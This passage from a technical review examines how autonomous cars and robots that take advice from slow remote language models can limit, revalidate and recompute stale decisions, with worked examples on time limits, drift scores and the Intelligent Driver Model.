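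Ma and colleagues start the time limit when the remote model generates its advice, which leaves out a request time of up to 5 s. Ordinary advice can lag almost 7 s behind the cameras, and in that time the car drives up to 77 m at the test's cruising speed of 11 m/s. A lane change can begin based on images almost 10 s old. These are worst cases, and most answers presumably arrive well before the timeout. But any delay in sending the images to the remote model makes them older without using up the limit, so the limit gives less protection when the network is slow.

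Starting the clock even later makes this worse. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla through a course of cones in an empty car park. Each command included a duration of 5 to 60 s, counted from when the car accepted it, after which the car braked. This stops the car if a model stops sending commands, but it doesn't limit how old the image behind a command can be. Grok 4.6 sent one command 17 s after its last image, and Claude Fable 5.1 sent one after 55 s.

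Whether a time limit starts when the model's input is captured or when its output arrives matters less if the model is fast. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) describes a robot that keeps farther from obstacles when a vision-language model rates the scene as needing caution. The robot discards each rating 1.8 s after it arrives and then relies on distance and speed alone. A rating takes 0.158 s on average, so it is typically just under 2 s old when it expires. If the server took 3 s, however, the rating would still be used for the full 1.8 s and would be 4.8 s old when it expired.

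Counting from the observation closes this gap but can cause the opposite failure. If every answer takes 3 s and the limit is 2 s, every answer has expired when it arrives, and the car never uses the model's advice. *LSRE* (2025), which trains a small onboard network to reproduce a large model's judgements of road danger, reports similar delays for the large model over a cloud connection. The median time from receiving a camera frame to the decision was 2.9 s, and the 95th percentile was 3.7 s. A 2 s limit would have rejected more than half of these answers, and probably nearly all of them. The fixed deadline that Shraga and colleagues tested appears to have refused every approval, and it probably failed in the same way.

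Measuring the time limit from generation would make those answers acceptable again, but the images would be just as old. It is better to measure from the observation and choose a limit that typical answers can meet. If that limit is too long for safe driving, the model is too slow for that decision.

The car can count the time limit from the observation without synchronising its clock with the server's. It can record when it took the image, store that time with the request's number, and compare it with its own clock when the answer returns. Peng and colleagues attach the camera frame's time to each request in this way.

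The age of an input must also be counted from the right moment. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a solar-assisted robot, warns that an image may not become available in memory at the time the camera took it. This difference can decide whether a model meets a deadline. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models on a parked vehicle against a deadline of 1.2 s. DriveVA met the deadline on median computing time, but every one of its plans was late when time was counted from the exposure of the newest image. Another model used two images, and counting from the older one gave an age of 2.01 s at the 95th percentile. The stricter choice is to count from the oldest image that the decision depends on.

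The controller also has to keep checking an answer's age after accepting it. *ViTrail* (2026), a system that sends mobile video to a remote model for analysis, limits how old a result can be when the system stops using it. If the system checked age only on arrival, a result could get much older while still in use if the next one came late.

### Why one limit does not suit every decision

Ma and colleagues allow 5 s for lane-change advice, longer than for ordinary advice, although a gap in traffic can close within a second. The longer limit is defensible because the reason for changing lanes, such as a lane closure, lasts, and the car checks the gap itself just before moving. Without that check, 5 s would be hard to justify.

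*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists driving questions whose right answer can change during a delay. Its system is designed for remote human operators, who face the same difficulty. The answer to "Can I enter the intersection before the pedestrian reaches the crosswalk?" may change from yes to no in a second or two. Advice to use the left lane because of a closure ahead may change to advice to wait, even though the closure is still there. These examples are not measurements, but they show why a time limit based on the kind of manoeuvre is still crude.

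Age is also a poor measure of how far a vehicle has moved. In the car park, the Corolla moved 2.1 m during Fable's 55 s and 7.4 m during Grok's 17 s. A 30 s limit would have rejected Fable's command and accepted Grok's, although the car had moved much farther since Grok's image. Peng and colleagues' delivery robot travels at most 2.5 m within its 5 s limit, while Ma and colleagues' car covers 22 m in 2 s at its cruising speed.

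How the controller uses the model's advice also matters. When Peng and colleagues' robot followed the model's chosen path until another choice arrived, a human had to take over 8.15 times per 100 m, compared with 3.49 times without the model. The rate was 0.87 when the robot kept computing new paths and used the model's choice only as a preference among them that faded over time. Both ways of using the model had the same 5 s limit, which was evidently too long for following a path directly. In simulation, following the path directly began to fail badly once the delay exceeded 2 s.

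A limit that is slightly too long can do a lot of harm if performance drops suddenly. In one robot task, *TIDAL* (2026) reused a slow model's stored intention for more and more steps. The success rate fell from 0.72 at 16 steps to 0.60 at 44, then dropped sharply at 48. Nothing else in this task was moving, so the sharp drop might come sooner in a task with moving objects.

Peng and colleagues point out that a strict cutoff can also cause trouble, because network delays vary and the system can switch at the worst moments between full trust in the advice and none. Gradually reducing the weight of old advice makes the change less abrupt. Their deployed robot still needs a hard stop, though, and with its settings the advice has 37% of its original weight when the 5 s limit removes it.

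Advice to proceed and advice to stop should also expire differently. The car can slow down when advice to proceed expires, but it should not drive on just because advice to stop has expired, since missing information is not evidence that the road is clear. The *Zephyron* design explicitly requires that losing the model's output not produce a "clear path" indication. Ma and colleagues' onboard software likewise keeps a stop in force until three observations in a row are clear, however long that takes. With this approach, the car may wait too long, as in the roadwork failures described earlier.

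### When advice expires during a manoeuvre

A car halfway into the next lane should not necessarily stop when the advice to change lanes expires, because stopping would block both lanes and the lane it left may no longer be free. Ma and colleagues therefore use the time limit to decide whether a lane change may begin, and let one that has begun continue.

During the manoeuvre, the car drives at no more than 4 m/s, stops manoeuvring after at most 8 s, and abandons the attempt if the onboard model reports a new moving hazard. In the worst case, the lane change ends almost 18 s after the cameras took the images that prompted it. At 4 m/s the car can travel 32 m in 8 s, but it checked only 20 m ahead, so the last 12 m depend entirely on what it senses at the time.

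Ramabadran and colleagues used a simpler rule, which was to brake whenever a command expired. This was reasonable in an empty car park with a safety driver, but it made turning harder because the Corolla's steering system turns the wheels only while the car is rolling. From a standstill, the system took a median of 4.0 s to complete 90% of a steering change, compared with 1.9 s when the car was already moving. Fable took a median of 22.2 s to send a motion command after its previous call to the car's software, so its commands kept expiring. In its second attempt, the car was moving only 15% of the time. Stopping after every expired command would also be dangerous on a motorway.

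### Choosing a limit

The model's response times set a lower bound on a useful limit. For a car to accept 95% of answers, the limit must be at least the 95th percentile of their age on arrival. If the car also needs advice without gaps, each answer must stay usable until the next one arrives. For the cloud model timed in *LSRE*, with a request every 3 s, that requires a limit of about 3 + 3.7 = 6.7 s.

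Engineers should measure response times in the complete system. Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, ran three Llama 3 models 300 times each and set each model's deadline at its slowest response time (186, 250 and 613 ms). Some answers still missed their deadlines in the full simulation, partly because the rest of the program slowed the models and called them every 100 ms.

The nearest hazard sets the upper bound. Suppose the advice is to keep the current speed and there is a stationary obstacle ahead. The advice must expire while the car still has room to brake:

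latest safe age = (distance at the observation − braking distance − safety margin) / speed

The table assumes braking at 6 m/s² and a margin of 5 m. The last column shows how long the car could use an answer that took 3.7 s to arrive.

| Distance at the observation | Speed | Latest safe age | Time left to use the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 11 m/s | 4.1 s | 0.4 s |
| 40 m | 11 m/s | 2.3 s | none |
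| 40 m | 5 m/s | 6.6 s | 2.9 s |

No time limit works in the second row, because one long enough to allow the answer would leave too little room to brake. The car has to slow down or decide without the remote model. The third row shows how much time the car gains by slowing down.

Engineers calculated such limits before language models were used in cars. *Zhuyi* (2022) works out a tolerable delay for each surrounding road user. *SEO* (2023) uses "safety expiration times" based on the distance and direction of an obstacle, and *EnergyShield* (2023) limits how long a car may wait for a remote answer. For a car 10 m behind another that suddenly brakes, *COLA* (2023) gives a tolerable delay of only 622 ms at 20 km/h and 411 ms at 35 km/h. A remote model that takes seconds to answer is too slow here, whatever its expiry limit, so the car needs a fast onboard response.

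*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to emergency vehicles that request a green light. A roadside computer may grant the request only if it has recent evidence that nobody has tampered with its software. The evidence may be no older than the vehicle's distance divided by its speed, which is 5 s for a vehicle 100 m away at 20 m/s and 10 s at half that speed. This limit is generous, since the lights also need time to change.

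They measure staleness from when the evidence was produced and lateness from when the vehicle made its request, because stale evidence calls for more frequent checks and a late decision calls for a faster response. But evidence produced before the request is always older than the time spent deciding. If the age limit is no longer than the time allowed for the decision, every late decision also counts as stale. Their scheme reports staleness first, so the log would then never show that the decision process was too slow.

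Sudden braking ahead can shorten a distance-based limit within a fraction of a second, so the controller has to recalculate the limit from its own sensors at every control step, rather than set it once when the advisory arrives.

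## How can a system check, at the moment of use, that a decision still applies?

Revalidation means testing, before each use, whether the assumptions behind a decision still hold, instead of judging the decision by its age alone. The system stores these assumptions with the decision, as conditions that a simple program can evaluate. For example, it might store advice to overtake with the condition that the left lane is clear for 30 m.

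A condition helps only if it covers what has changed. *AgenticCache* (2026) describes robots that reuse familiar sequences of steps, such as walking to an object and then grasping it. Robots that followed these sequences regardless of changes around them did worse than robots that consulted GPT-5. Another robot might already have taken the object, and checking a stored condition that the object is still in place would reveal this. The check for a clear lane before a cloud-advised lane change, described in the previous section, works the same way.

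### How Steins;Gate Drive builds a forecast

Qiu and Schotten designed their driving system, Steins;Gate Drive, around such conditions. It controls a car in highway-env, a simple traffic simulator, on a three-lane motorway with 20 other vehicles. Once per simulated second, the car speeds up, slows down, changes lane left or right, or carries on.

Before the LLM is involved, a program works out what might follow from each action. It generates three kinds of simulated future:

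- Alpha futures assume that the car accelerates or brakes steadily and that nothing unusual happens. A more pessimistic variant reduces the gaps.
- Beta futures make one nearby vehicle behave badly. The car in front brakes hard, the car behind rushes up, or a neighbour cuts in.
- Gamma futures add a hazard from a fixed list, such as a blocked lane or poor visibility.

The program scores every future, mainly on the gap in front, the time to collision and the estimated collision risk, and gives the LLM a shortlist to pick from. The LLM's choice depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.4 mini picked an alpha future 97% of the time with the ordinary prompt, but 13% of the time with a prompt to treat all three kinds of future as equal evidence. Qiu and Schotten did not replay the rejected futures, so it is unclear which choices were better.

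The LLM gives its answer in a fixed template, which the system stores as a forecast. The main parts are:

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | carry on as before |
| Horizon, the longest time the forecast may be used | 4 s |
| Validity condition, which must stay true | front gap of at least 12 m |
| Abort condition, which must stay false | time to collision below 2 s |
| Fallback | slow down |
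| Authority level | medium |

Conditions may refer only to the front gap, the shortest time to collision and a "drift score" (explained below). If the software cannot parse a condition, it discards the whole forecast and takes the action with the best score. The controller therefore never has to interpret free text while driving.

### One forecast, step by step

The controller drops a forecast as soon as any one of four things happens:

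- The horizon has passed.
- A validity condition has become false.
- An abort condition has become true.
- The drift score has risen above its threshold.

It then uses the fallback and requests a new forecast. The authority level sets only the drift threshold, so a forecast with high authority must still meet all its other conditions.

The drift score measures how much worse the situation is than the chosen future predicted:

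drift = *w*₁ × gap shortfall + *w*₂ × time-to-collision shortfall + *w*₃ × wrong lane

Each shortfall is the predicted value minus the actual one, divided by the predicted value. It counts as zero if the actual value is better than predicted. The last term is 1 if the car is in a different lane from the one predicted and 0 otherwise. The total cannot exceed 1.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m behind another travelling at 23 m/s. The LLM picks the future in which both hold their speed for 4 s, which would leave a gap of 32 m and a time to collision of 16 s. The forecast has the conditions in the table above. For illustration, let the three weights be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and the drift threshold 0.35. One second into the forecast, the front car starts braking at 4 m/s².

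| Time | Front gap | Time to collision | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 38 m | 19 s | 0 | forecast kept |
| 2 s | 34 m | 5.7 s | 0.26 | forecast kept |
| 3 s | 26 m | 2.6 s | 0.41 | dropped because of drift |
| 4 s | 14 m | 1.0 s | 0.60 | abort condition also true |

Braking at 8 m/s² from 3 s still keeps the cars at least 13.5 m apart. Without the drift score, the controller would have kept using the forecast until 4 s, and the car would have hit the one in front 1.2 s later despite braking. The 12 m condition would still have held at 4 s, because the gap would have been 14 m and the condition ignores closing speed.

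Much of the trouble comes from testing the conditions only once a second. A controller that tested them every 0.1 s would have detected at 3.4 s that the time to collision had fallen below 2 s, early enough to keep the cars about 5 m apart. The protection a condition gives therefore depends on both its threshold and how often the controller tests it.

### What the test drives measured

Qiu and Schotten tested each setting on the same ten traffic arrangements, for 20 decisions each. The table shows the results of varying the horizon with GPT-5.4 mini. The third column is the effective lag plus the horizon, which gives the time the model calls took.

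| Horizon | Effective lag | Time for model calls | Mean speed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h | 0 of 10 |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h | 0 of 10 |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h | 0 of 10 |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h | 0 of 10 |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h | 0 of 10 |

Effective lag is defined as

effective lag = time to choose a forecast + time to choose an action − horizon

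The formula includes the second term because the main version of the system calls an LLM again to turn the stored forecast and the current scene into an action. The calls took about 4 s at every horizon, so the effective lag fell at longer horizons only because the formula subtracts a larger number. A lag of zero means that a forecast lasts as long as the calls take. This helps in planning how often to call the model, but the car may still act on old information. A longer horizon also allows the decision age to grow. With a 12 s horizon, the car may follow a forecast for 12 s on top of the time the model took to produce it.

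The measure also makes comparisons with direct driving misleading. When GPT-5.4 mini drove directly, without stored forecasts, its lag was its response time, 0.97 s. With stored forecasts and a 3 s horizon, its lag was 0.40 s, even though the calls took 3.40 s.

The simulator also seems to have paused while the models computed. DeepSeek-v4-flash took 20.3 s per decision when driving directly, about as long as an entire run, yet it completed all ten runs at an average of 81 km/h. If the simulator did pause, the traffic never changed during a model's computation, and the drives tested only the effect of holding a forecast for longer.

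Qiu and Schotten interpret the drop to 50 km/h as a sign that outdated forecasts make the car cautious rather than dangerous. The evidence for this is weak, because a 12 s forecast covers 60% of a run and a few slow choices could account for much of the drop.

### Do the conditions prevent crashes?

Qiu and Schotten also varied the drift threshold. Setting it to 1 switches the drift check off, because the score cannot exceed 1. The car still had no collisions at that setting. They conclude that safety depends mostly on the validity and abort conditions.

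The drives cannot support that conclusion, because none of the 20 settings in the parameter tests produced a collision. Five models that drove directly, with no stored conditions, had no collisions either. The traffic may have been too easy for any of the checks to matter.

One comparison suggests that the conditions alone are not enough. In a version called deterministic replay, the controller applied the same kinds of conditions but did not consult an LLM about each action. With forecasts from Qwen3-235B, one of the ten replay runs ended in a collision, while the same model had none when it drove directly or when the full system used it. A single collision could be chance, but the result doesn't show that the conditions kept the car safe.

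Ten crash-free runs are also weak evidence of safety. A driver that crashes in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of completing ten without a crash. Every setting used the same ten traffic arrangements, so the tests together provide less evidence than 200 separate drives would.

A better test would remove the stored conditions and use traffic in which cars do crash. No run did this, though highway-env can produce such traffic. In *Jev with Foresight* (2026), the decision model Jev crashed in 26.0% of trials in a merging scenario. When a program also gave it the predicted consequences of each action, the rate fell to 2.4%. This supports the way Steins;Gate Drive presents simulated futures to its LLM, but provides little evidence about stored conditions, since Jev makes a new decision in about 0.25 s.

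### Comparing the scene with a snapshot

A system can also measure how much the whole scene has changed since it made a plan. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* for a simulated robot that rescues objects from fire, flood and wind. Their simulator advances 30 frames for every second the model spends computing. In the fire scenes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the objects' value when the simulator paused for it and 10% when the simulator kept running. Stale decisions explain only part of the loss, because the robot also stood still while it waited.

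In one version of their system, an LLM writes an ordered list of objects to fetch, and the robot stores it with a snapshot of the scene. A program then computes

staleness = λ₁ × time + λ₂ × robot movement + λ₃ × object change + λ₄ × hazard change

If the score reaches 0.6, the robot discards the plan and the LLM writes a new one. Hazard change is the average change across a map of the fire, flood or wind, relative to the strongest hazard on the map. Object change is the share of objects that have moved, gone in or out of view, or been rescued, with valuable objects counting for more:

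object change = total weight of changed objects / total weight of all objects

An object's weight is 1 + β × its value. Suppose β is 1 and the room holds two objects worth 5 and three worth 1. The weights are then 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. If a flood removes one of the objects worth 5, the object change is 6/18, or 0.33.

This shows a weakness of combining everything into one score. If each of the four parts has a weight of 0.25, losing the valuable object adds only 0.08 to the total, so the robot could keep heading for an object that is no longer there. A simple check that the target is still in place would fail immediately.

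The snapshot score also rises when a plan succeeds, because the robot moves and rescues objects as the plan intended. The drift score in Steins;Gate Drive avoids this by comparing the current state with the predicted one, but it needs a prediction to compare against, while a snapshot score can be used with any plan.

The robot with stored plans saved 40% of the objects' value on average, compared with 25% for the best LLM that decided one action at a time. Adding a second LLM to review the current action in the background raised the result to 44%. The staleness score may have contributed little to these gains. The stored-plan robot appears to have used a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 expert examples, and that training alone improved the step-by-step GPT-3.5 robot's result from 25% to 35%. That would leave five points for the combined effect of planning ahead, waiting for the model less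 often and using the staleness score. Zheng and colleagues did not report a run without the score or with a different threshold.

### Conditions written by a model

Engineers can't write conditions by hand for every instruction, so several systems have a model do it. In *DoReMi*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) had an LLM write each step of a robot's plan and the conditions that must stay true during that step, such as "robot holds box". Every 0.2 seconds, a smaller vision-language model checked whether each condition still held.

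With this check, a robot arm stacking blocks with placement errors of up to 3 cm succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 31% when it followed the plan without checks. A method called Inner Monologue, which used the same vision model to describe the scene after each step, reached 75%. With perfect information, Inner Monologue reached 91%, even though it still checked only between steps. In this task, the accuracy of the checks therefore mattered more than their frequency. Late checks are riskier in traffic, however, because vehicles keep moving while fallen blocks stay where they are.

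In *Code-as-Monitor*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) avoided repeated model calls by having GPT-4o write a short program for each step. The program tracks points on the objects and tests conditions such as whether a pan is within 15° of level. Under severe disturbances, its success rate was 28.7% higher than the methods they compared it with. According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), this approach misses failures in which nothing visibly moves.

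A model can also leave out a condition that matters. *MIND* (Abouagour, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a simulated robot that stores a judgement about each room, such as whether it contains a mug. For each instruction, an LLM lists in advance the kinds of change that could affect these judgements. If the instruction is to bring the nearest mug, moving the robot can change which mug is nearest but not which rooms contain mugs. If someone takes the mug from the kitchen, the robot has to recheck only the kitchen.

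Across 240 sequences of five events, this method reached the same 1,200 decisions as checking every room after every event, with an average of 11.2 room checks per sequence instead of 30.6. A fixed rule that watched only the contents of rooms got every decision right in 47.9% of sequences. Asking the LLM after each event whether anything needed checking did better, at 65.8%, but its answers were inconsistent. For this robot at least, settling the conditions in advance was more reliable.

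The lists of things that could change a judgement were less reliable for an unfamiliar kind of instruction. When the robot had to find a chair in an adjacent room connected by an open door, closing the door could make a stored judgement wrong. Phi-4, the LLM in the main system, left doors off the list in 44% of attempts. Abouagour and colleagues fixed this by treating every kind of change the model mentioned as a possible reason to check again. The repaired lists led to no wrong decisions and required 18.3 room checks per sequence, compared with 30.4 for checking everything.

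This suggests including a condition whenever its relevance is in doubt. A missing condition could leave a stale judgement in use, while an unnecessary one only made the robot run some extra checks. The choice is harder in a car, where every failed condition may trigger braking.

Conditions also cannot correct a judgement that was wrong from the start. When Phi-4 also judged the rooms, it got all five decisions right in only 34.2% of sequences, whether the robot checked every room or only the affected ones.

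*Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on combining LLMs with runtime checks, warns against accepting model-written conditions without checking them. In Steins;Gate Drive, the LLM that picks the future also fills in the condition template. If it underestimates the danger of following closely, it may pick a risky future and set the gap threshold too low. Engineers can limit this by setting minimum thresholds that the model can raise but not lower.

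### Hazards without a condition

The vocabulary for conditions in Steins;Gate Drive covers only the front gap, the time to collision and drift, so no condition can refer to a traffic light. If a light ahead turns red on an empty road, every condition still holds. Adding traffic lights to the vocabulary would solve that case, but not other cases that nobody anticipated.

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) gave 100 unsafe commands to robot safety systems. Two systems that rely on constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of them. The test measured missing rules rather than stale decisions, because it took place before the robots started moving, but a rule that is missing at the start is also missing when the situation changes. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), RoboGuard's constraints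 can also fail if its description of the surroundings is wrong.

SafeGate, which Obi and colleagues built, authorised none of the 100 commands. An LLM identifies hazards in each command, and a program matches them to safety conditions written by people. If the program finds no match, the robot does not start until someone has written a condition. SafeGate can only help with hazards that the LLM identifies in advance. While the robot works, SafeGate tests the conditions before and after each action, so it could miss a hazard that appears halfway through a long action.

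A system can also watch for anything unusual. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) pairs a fast detector that flags unusual scenes with a slower LLM that judges whether they matter. In one quadrotor flight, the detector raised an alarm after 3.0 s and the LLM answered 1.5 s later. The safe options changed in that time, so the system has to keep its landing sites within reach while it waits for the LLM. Such a detector can catch hazards that nobody listed, but it can't replace conditions on gaps and speeds, because ordinary events, such as a car braking ahead, can also be dangerous.

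### When the sensor readings are old

A check at the moment of use still relies on readings from slightly earlier. Suppose the controller in the two-car example tests its conditions every 0.1 s, but each reading is already 0.5 s old. The controller aborts at 3.9 s instead of 3.4 s, so the car brakes too late and hits the one in front at a relative speed of about 8 m/s, even though the condition and its threshold haven't changed.

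The controller can allow for the delay by assuming the worst that could have happened since the reading. If it assumes that the front car has been braking at 8 m/s² for the past 0.5 s, it aborts at 3.1 s, and the cars stay about 11 m apart.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle to a shield, a program that checks every action and replaces unsafe ones. The shield accounts for every position that another road user could have reached since the last reading. A pedestrian who can move 1 m in half a second might be up to 3 m away from a position recorded 1.5 s ago. In the driving simulator CARLA, the shield braked earlier as the delay grew, and it prevented collisions in all the intersection scenarios tested.

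The extra caution can make a system less effective at its task. In a grid game, a robot collected treasure while its shield kept it from colliding with a child who chased it. When the readings went from current to three steps old, the shield's interventions rose from 90.9 to 122.0 per game, and the treasure collected fell from 42.5 to 26.8 pieces.

This method needs an upper limit on the delay, because the range of possible positions keeps growing until a new reading arrives. The controller should check the age of each reading as well as its value, and treat a condition as failed when the reading it depends on is too old.

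## Which parts of a stored decision can be kept, and which must be recomputed?

A stored decision can pass every check and still contain an outdated number. For example, advice to follow the car ahead may stay sound for a minute, but the right amount of braking changes within a fraction of a second. Storing the two separately lets the controller keep the advice and recompute the braking amount.

| Part | Example | What the controller does with it |
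|---|---|---|
| Intent | follow the car ahead with a 2 s gap | keeps it until it expires or a check fails |
| Derived quantities | a gap of 50 m, braking at 1 m/s² | recomputes them at every control step |
| Assumptions | the car ahead stays in this lane | checks them before each use |

Whether a number belongs to the intent depends on why the model chose it. "Drive at 8 m/s" is an intent if 8 m/s is the speed limit. If the model chose 8 m/s because the car ahead was doing 8 m/s, the intent was to match that car's speed, and the system should store that intent instead of the number.

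The system has to write down the assumptions when it makes the decision, because a later program can't reliably work them out from the answer. Merimi and colleagues recommend recording each decision with its times and the facts it depends on.

### What happens to a frozen number

"Keep a 2 s gap" means 50 m at 25 m/s and 22 m at 11 m/s. If the system stores only the 50 m and traffic slows to 11 m/s, the car follows 4.5 s behind the one in front. If it stores only the 22 m and traffic speeds up to 25 m/s, the gap shrinks to 0.9 s.

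A stored acceleration goes wrong faster because its effect on speed adds up. Braking at 2 m/s² for 1.5 s slows a car from 15 to 12 m/s. Holding the same command for another 1.5 s slows it to 9 m/s, whether or not the car still needs to slow down.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of holding a command for one extra 50 ms step. They drove 32 short routes in the CARLA simulator with the same trained network on two schedules. The network computed a new command at every step on the first schedule, and at every second step on the other, repeating the last command in between.

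| Result | Repeated commands | Fresh commands |
|---|---|---|
| Route completed | 82.1% | 94.0% |
| Route deviations per km | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Red-light violations per km | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Infraction score (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Fresh commands kept the car on its route much better. The infraction score got worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the car getting farther and meeting more traffic. The overall driving score hardly changed. The repeated-command results come from a single run, so chance may explain some of the differences. The agent also runs seven red lights per kilometre, so it has problems that fresher commands will not solve.

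### The Intelligent Driver Model

To recompute a number, the controller needs a rule that connects it to the intent. For following another car, a standard choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used in 2000 to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration as

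acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ − (*s*\* / *s*)²]

where the desired gap *s*\* is

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | the car's own speed | current measurement |
| *s* | gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | current measurement |
| Δ*v* | own speed minus the speed of the car ahead | current measurement |
| *v*₀ | target speed on an empty road | stored decision |
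| *T* | time gap | stored decision |
| *s*₀ | gap to leave when traffic is standing still | fixed setting |
| *a* | maximum acceleration | fixed setting |
| *b* | comfortable braking | fixed setting |
| δ | how sharply acceleration fades near the target speed, usually 4 | fixed setting |

On an empty road, only the speed term matters, and the acceleration falls to zero as the car reaches its target speed. Behind another car, the gap term makes the car brake when the gap is too small. The desired gap grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead, so it starts braking early.

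Suppose the model has advised a target speed of 30 m/s and a time gap of 2 s, and the fixed settings are *s*₀ = 2 m, *a* = 1.5 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s² and δ = 4. The same stored advice then gives very different accelerations:

| Situation | Own speed | Speed ahead | Gap | Desired gap | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 72 m | 52 m | 0.0 m/s² |
| The car ahead slows down | 25 m/s | 20 m/s | 60 m | 88 m | −2.5 m/s² |
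| The car ahead leaves the road | 25 m/s | – | – | – | +0.8 m/s² |
| Slow traffic | 11 m/s | 11 m/s | 50 m | 24 m | +1.1 m/s² |

In slow traffic the car closes up, because 50 m is far more than it needs at 11 m/s.

The steady gap at 25 m/s is 72 m, although 2 s at that speed is only 50 m. When both cars hold the same speed, the formula settles at

steady gap = (*s*₀ + *vT*) / √(1 − (*v* / *v*₀)^δ)

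This is close to *s*₀ + *vT* at low speeds but grows beyond that as the car approaches its target speed. To follow at exactly 50 m here, the controller would need a *T* of about 1.4 s. If a model's advice is "2 s", engineers should therefore check what gap the controller actually keeps.

In the first section's two-car example, the model advised keeping the current speed. The formula would have made a large difference if the model had instead advised following with a 2 s gap, even if this advice had also arrived after 2 s. By then the gap was 35.5 m and the cars were closing at 6 m/s. With the settings above, the formula gives braking of 10 m/s², more than the car can manage, so the car would have braked as hard as it could and stopped with plenty of room. The model's observation would have been just as old, but the controller would have used the current gap.

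### Letting the model choose settings or behaviours

*CoMAL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM to set some of this formula's parameters for simulated self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers. The cars exchange messages to agree on roles, such as leader and follower. Each car's LLM then sets the target speed, maximum acceleration and minimum spacing, while the time gap, comfortable braking and exponent stay constant. The formula computes the acceleration from these values.

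A number recomputed from current data can still be wrong if the formula is flawed. CoMAL also uses a corrected formula for the desired gap, which matters when the car ahead pulls away. Suppose the car is doing 11 m/s, the one in front is 20 m away and doing 25 m/s, and the other settings are as before. The original desired gap is about −20 m. Squaring it removes the minus sign, so the car brakes very slightly when it should speed up. CoMAL never lets the speed-dependent part fall below zero, so the car accelerates at about 1.5 m/s² instead.

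A model can also choose whole behaviours. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn a passenger's request into a sequence of behaviours drawn from five options: keep lane, change left, change right, accelerate and brake. For example, "I feel unsafe" might become a left lane change, then acceleration, then lane keeping.

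In one call, the LLM writes a short program that sets when the car switches from one behaviour to the next, for instance when a gap exceeds 20 m. A separate planner for each behaviour recomputes the car's path at every step from current sensor data. The stored program therefore contains no path that could go out of date, but its sequence of behaviours still reflects the traffic at the time of the request.

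Liu and colleagues tested the system on 1,050 pairs of instructions and traffic scenes. It completed 64% to 200% more instructions than other systems built to carry out passengers' requests. Liu and colleagues also report that it tolerates considerable model delay. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from recomputing the path.

### When recomputing applies a change twice

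Recomputing can also add an error. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and the model's output is to slow by 3 m/s, which gives a target of 12 m/s. If the controller applies that output again at 12 m/s, the target drops to 9 m/s. If it recalculates the target from the current speed at every control step, the target is always 3 m/s below the car's speed, and the car brakes to a stop.

The safest remedy is to store the reference point, either by saving the 15 m/s with the advice or by immediately converting the advice to "at most 12 m/s". Programmers call the converted instruction idempotent, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.

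The reference point should be the speed in the model's observation. If the car has already slowed to 13 m/s by the time the advice arrives, subtracting 3 m/s from the current speed gives 10 m/s instead of the intended 12. Some robot systems reduce this mismatch by giving the model a prediction of the state the robot will be in when the answer arrives. The target should also be "at most 12 m/s", because if the car has slowed to 10 m/s for some other reason, advice to slow down should not make it speed up.

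Alternatively, the system can mark the change as applied and ignore any repeat. This works for a change that happens all at once, such as adding half a second to the time gap. It works less well for a change of speed, because something may interrupt the braking halfway and the mark does not show how much of the change is left.

### A speed change on a ring road

This distinction matters in the pipeline that Qi and Guan (2026) describe in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, which simulates 22 cars on a 230 m circular road. Every 0.5 s, an LLM receives each car's speed, the gap and relative speed to the car ahead, and the last 5 s of history. It returns a change of speed between −2 and +2 m/s.

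The program adds this change to the car's current speed to get a desired speed, which it caps at 8.33 m/s (30 km/h). In one logged decision, the car was travelling at 7 m/s and the model's output was an increase of 2 m/s, so the program set the desired speed to 8.33 m/s instead of 9 m/s. According to the supplement, the program recalculates the desired speed from the current speed each cycle and does not accumulate the changes.

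But another part of the supplement describes the change as an increment to the current *desired* speed. If a car is doing 7 m/s with a desired speed of 8 m/s, "slow by 1 m/s" means 6 m/s relative to the actual speed but 7 m/s relative to the desired one. Anyone who stores changes has to state which reference applies.

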